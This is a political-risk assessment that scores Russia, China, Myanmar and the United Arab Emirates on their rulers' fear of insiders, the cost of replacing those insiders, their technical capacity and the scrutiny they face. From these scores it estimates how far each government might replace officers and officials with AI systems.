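The regime-type label adds no points to a government's score, because purges and private guards already help determine the label and would be counted twice. The label is used to identify the insiders.

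| Score | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of insiders | Orderly succession, no recent purges | Some purges, or a disputed succession | Recent plots or mutinies, and nowhere safe to go |
| Cost of replacing them | Few supporters would lose anything | Supporters would lose out but are poorly organized | The regime's main supporters would lose out and could fight back |
| Capacity | Lacks the systems, data and technicians | Has some systems, but with poor data or unreliable supplies | Builds its own systems and has good records |
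| Scrutiny | Nobody can object safely | Some can object, but they rarely inspect anything | An independent body can inspect and stop a project |

Fear and cost combine into a single score for willingness:

willingness = fear − cost + 3, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 5

When the cost score is 3, willingness equals the fear score. A ruler with a fear score of 4 and a cost score of 5 has a willingness score of 2. This calculation is a rough version of the earlier replacement rule.

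The assessment keeps the scores for willingness, capacity and scrutiny separate, because adding them up could give a rich state with no motive the same total as a frightened ruler with no computers. The smaller of the willingness and capacity scores is an estimate of how far replacement is likely to go. This assumes that a 3 on one scale is comparable to a 3 on the other, which is debatable. The scrutiny score indicates how likely somebody is to catch a mistake.

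### Russia

The standard regime coding, the *Autocratic Regime Data Set* of Geddes, Wright and Frantz, stops in 2010, and there seem to be no later official personalism scores for any of the four governments. An analyst therefore has to score each government on the eight items by hand. Russia meets at least seven. For example, Putin's supporters formed the United Russia party after he took power, and he created the National Guard in 2016. The eighth is doubtful because it depends on whether the officers he has jailed received fair trials. Knutsen, in Science Norway, also classifies Russia as personalist.

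Russia's parliament can legally remove a president for treason or another grave crime if two high courts agree. Putin's allies control all of these bodies, so the people who could remove him are probably those who command armed men or guard him.

**Fear: 4.** At the end of August 2026, *The Economist* quoted a source close to Putin who said that Putin would like to end the war in Ukraine but feared the anger of the population and the elites, and believed they would kill him. Reuters had reported a similar fear of "the army and the people" a year before. In *Fear and Rumors in the Kremlin*, Pertsev (2026) thinks the sources probably do know Putin, but notes that the leadership sometimes authorizes people to pass messages to Western media. The claim that Putin can't safely make peace is useful to the Kremlin in negotiations with Washington. Pertsev also thinks it is rash to speak of an anti-war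 front within the elites. The Wagner mutiny is firmer evidence of danger, but it happened three years ago.

**Cost: 3.** Putin's system relies on associates he has known for decades, most of them within five years of his age, 74. *There's a New Generation Rising in the Kremlin* (Petrov 2026) describes them as becoming less effective managers, and since 2024 Putin has been personally managing their replacement. He has turned to younger people he already knew rather than to machines, including some former adjutants whom he first tested as regional governors. The older men would lose a good deal if machines took over their institutions, but there is little sign that they could organize against him.

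Willingness is therefore 4 − 3 + 3 = 4.

**Capacity: 3.** Russia builds attack drones in large numbers, but its government data are poor. Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist in Oslo, told Science Norway that officials manipulate the economic figures so much that it is hard to know anything for sure, and that the intelligence services misled Putin about how easily he could win in Ukraine. Software relying on these figures and reports would repeat their errors.

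**Russia scores 1 on scrutiny.** Pertsev notes that Putin started the war without public discussion or approval, so he would hardly need anyone's consent to automate a guard unit. The latest reshuffle also sharply weakened the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin.

### China

China is now best described as a hybrid of party and personal rule. It meets five or six of the eight items. Xi Jinping didn't found the Communist Party and hasn't created a separate armed force, but he controls the security apparatus and decides which officers get promoted. It is debatable whether the party's top committee merely approves his decisions. Blattman and colleagues write that Xi and Putin have systematically removed institutional checks, though Russia was never as institutionalized as China. Knutsen already classes China as personalist.

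The Central Committee elects the party's general secretary, so its members could in principle choose someone other than Xi. But observers widely expect him to win a fourth term in about a year, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

**China scores 4 on fear.** More than 100 senior officers have lost their posts or disappeared from view since 2022, according to *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The allegations against the two most prominent generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, included disloyalty as well as corruption (Ruberry, *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'*, 2026). The army's own newspaper said their removal had eliminated a political danger (The New Indian Express, *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece*, 2026).

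It is hard to judge how much fear remains. The communique from October's plenum, published in People's Daily, lists "serious dangers" hidden in the party, state and military among the problems that Xi's leadership has removed. If Xi believes this, a 3 would be more accurate. But he has just expelled most of the generals on his own commission and may trust the next group even less, which would justify a 5. China Leadership Monitor, an online journal, argues that the purges show both Xi's power over individual subordinates and his failure to control the military bureaucracy.

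The **cost score is 4** because party careers tie officials across the country to the regime, and local officials have already shown they can obstruct a system they dislike. The score would be 5 if the purges hadn't left the army less able to retaliate.

That gives a willingness of 4 − 4 + 3 = 3.

**Capacity: 5.** China has the companies and the records it needs, though the purges may slow the army down.

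**Scrutiny: 2.** Ministries and provinces can still stall some projects, but the Central Military Commission can do little to restrain Xi.

### Myanmar

Myanmar's government is no longer a junta, but it remains a military regime with a civilian front. Min Aung Hlaing, who led the 2021 coup, gave up command of the armed forces on March 30, 2026, and became president on April 10, the day his government formally abolished the ruling commission. The constitution still gives the armed forces three ministries and a quarter of the seats in parliament, and retired officers lead the ruling Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP). The president has perhaps three of the eight marks of personal rule. He has put loyal men in command of the army, but he didn't create the party and doesn't control it.

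The new commander-in-chief, Ye Win Oo, is probably best placed to remove him. An 11-member defense council, which includes the president, the commander-in-chief and the speakers of parliament, can impose martial law and rule directly, but only if the president declares a state of emergency (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). That condition gives him limited protection, because in 2021 the army detained the president, and a vice president it had nominated took over and declared the emergency.

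**Fear: 4.** Min Aung Hlaing presided over some of the worst defeats in the army's history. *War by other means: the Tatmadaw's transition test* (Michaels 2026, International Institute for Strategic Studies) reports that senior commanders nevertheless left him in place because they worried that removing him by force would damage the army's cohesion. Geddes's model of officers would predict this. Some commanders hoped instead that the elections would dilute his power.

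Min Aung Hlaing's precautions suggest that he knows this. Ye Win Oo previously ran military intelligence, and *Myanmar's intelligence chiefs* (Selth 2026) attributes his promotion to loyalty. Since the coup, the intelligence services have also relied more on human and technical sources to monitor the security forces as well as the public. But loyalty may not last. According to Michaels, the army made Min Aung Hlaing himself commander-in-chief in 2011 because he was weak and presumably easy to control.

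Myanmar scores **5 for cost**. The officers are the regime's base, and they are armed. The USDP has also supplied tens of thousands of conscripts, raised militias and run much of the local administration. Removing people who do necessary work has hurt Myanmar's leaders before. In 2004, fearing their intelligence chief, Khin Nyunt, they arrested him, dismantled his organization, and imprisoned, dismissed or transferred more than 3,000 officers. Intelligence failures followed, and after mass protests in 2007 the generals rebuilt the organization.

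In July 2026 Min Aung Hlaing promised to continue conscription and strengthen the army and police, according to The Pioneer's *Myanmar's president outlines policy road map, criticises ASEAN peace plan* (2026). His willingness score is 4 − 5 + 3 = 2.

**Myanmar scores 1 for capacity.** It can import drones and surveillance equipment, but its intelligence agencies have long depended on human informers because the country is poor and isolated. It would need foreign help to run almost any system that replaced officers.

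**Scrutiny: 3.** This is the highest score of the four governments. The USDP won 81 percent of the available elected seats, according to the German broadcaster DW, or close to 60 percent of parliament when the army's seats are counted. Its leaders had told intermediaries that they would keep Min Aung Hlaing from becoming president, and the party's leader, Khin Yi, is now speaker of the lower house. ISP-Myanmar (2026), a research group, had expected Min Aung Hlaing to have serious trouble controlling parliament and the party. These rivals would want to know who commanded an automated force, but probably not how reliable its software was.

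Reports conflict on how much power the new Union Consultative Council has. Analysts cited by DW call it a super-body above the executive, legislature and judiciary. But an insider quoted in DVB's *Myanmar’s Union Consultative Council formed; National Defence and Security Council reformed* (2026) says it has no real power and that its chairmanship is a "consolation prize" for Soe Win, the former deputy commander. One report gives it five members and the other eleven. The council gets no extra point for scrutiny until it has blocked something.

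### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirates are a federation of seven monarchies, so none of the three types applies. The personalism items also fit monarchies poorly. Several concern a ruling party, and the lack of a party committee counts as a sign of personal power, which would raise the score of any monarchy that bans parties.

The rulers of the seven emirates elect the president, currently Mohamed bin Zayed, for five-year terms. Their important decisions need five votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. As ruler of Abu Dhabi, he casts one of those two votes, so the other rulers can hardly remove him. His own family might remove him. In 1966, with British support, the family replaced Shakhbut, then ruler of Abu Dhabi, with his brother Zayed, the current president's father.

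**The fear score is 2.** There have been no public purges of relatives. The president's brother Tahnoun, the national security adviser, has chaired G42, the country's best-known AI company. A president who feared his brothers would be unlikely to let one of them build the country's AI. But ruling families keep their quarrels private, so the evidence for this score is weak.

**Cost** is 3 because government jobs are an important way of sharing oil wealth with citizens. Clerks who lost these jobs could complain, but they couldn't stage a coup. Willingness is 2 − 3 + 3 = 2.

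**The government scores 4 for capacity.** It has money, its own companies and foreign partners for its AI agents, but it loses a point because it relies on foreign chips and suppliers.

**Scrutiny: 2.** Dubai's ruler has influence in federal affairs, but he is also the prime minister who announced the plan for AI agents. No parliament or court could easily stop it.

### The scores compared

| Government | Present type | Fear | Cost | Willingness | Capacity | Smaller of the two | Scrutiny |
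|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Personalist | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| China | Party-personalist hybrid | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Myanmar | Military, with a civilian front | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| United Arab Emirates | Monarchy | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Three of the four rulers have the same fear score, but they differ in the downsides of acting on that fear. Russia and China tie on how far replacement is likely to go. The Russian state can't replace as many officials and soldiers with AI as Putin wants, while Xi probably doesn't want to replace as many as he could.

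The willingness scores for China and the Emirates are the least certain, China's because the purges can plausibly be read in two ways, and the Emirates' because little is known about the family. The next table shows the effect of raising or lowering each score by a point. An equals sign marks a tie.

| China's willingness | Emirates' willingness | Order by willingness | Order by likely replacement |
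|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (original) | 2 (original) | Russia, China, Myanmar = Emirates | Russia = China, Emirates, Myanmar |
| 4 | 3 | Russia = China, Emirates, Myanmar | China, Russia = Emirates, Myanmar |
| 4 | 1 | Russia = China, Myanmar, Emirates | China, Russia, Myanmar = Emirates |
| 2 | 3 | Russia, Emirates, China = Myanmar | Russia = Emirates, China, Myanmar |
| 2 | 1 | Russia, China = Myanmar, Emirates | Russia, China, Myanmar = Emirates |

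The order changes every time, though Russia stays first or joint first in willingness and Myanmar stays last or joint last in likely replacement. The places in between depend on guesses. Even Russia's lead is only one point, so an analyst who dismissed the anonymous reports about Putin and lowered his fear score to 3 would put him level with Xi.

### Mistakes an analyst could make

The easiest mistake is to treat surveillance of citizens as replacement of insiders. An assessment makes this mistake when it describes cameras, protesters and blocked websites at length but doesn't name any officer or official whose job a machine has taken. Myanmar's monitoring of its own security forces is closer to the subject, but people still do the monitoring.

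Another mistake is to treat announcements as deployments. Signs that a system has only been announced include verbs in the future tense, percentages of "services" with no list of those services, and no staffing figures from before and after. An analyst who made this mistake would give the Emirates a much higher willingness score, because their government has announced more than any of the others.

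An analyst can spot an outdated label when the assessment names a body that no longer exists, such as Myanmar's State Administration Council, or relies on data that end years before the events. Updating the label only partly solves the problem, because datasets classify even past regimes differently. According to The Loop's *Before categorising autocracies, we need to count them accurately*, Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland count Russia as an autocracy in every year from 1992 to 2008, but Svolik counts it as a democracy until 2004. An analyst should therefore check whether the conclusion holds with a different dataset.

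Analysts may also mistake wartime need for distrust of soldiers. If a government uses machines at the front while recruiting as many soldiers as it can find, as in Russia and Myanmar, a shortage of troops is enough to explain their use.

### What should change a score

| Observation | Change |
|---|---|
| A ruler automates the force that answers only to him before any other, and its human members leave | Willingness up 1, or 2 if the army is short of men |
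| Xi leaves purged officers' posts empty while software takes over their work | China's willingness up 1 |
| Xi refills the military commission with generals who have followings of their own | China's fear down 1, scrutiny up 1 |
| Ye Win Oo refuses an order, or the president tries to dismiss him | Myanmar's fear up 1 |
| The Emirates' president takes AI companies away from his relatives and gives them to his private office | Emirates' fear up 1, scrutiny down 1 |
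| A foreign supplier cuts off chips or software updates | Capacity down 1 or more |
| A council, court or ministry makes the ruler withdraw a system | Scrutiny up 1 |

Peace in Ukraine would be especially informative about Russia's willingness. If the reports about Putin are right, his fear of the army and the elites should grow when the fighting stops, while the battlefield need for unmanned weapons declines. If he then sent autonomous units to guard sites around Moscow and reduced the National Guard, Russia's willingness score should be 5. If he instead found jobs for the returning officers and kept his existing guards, it should fall to 3.
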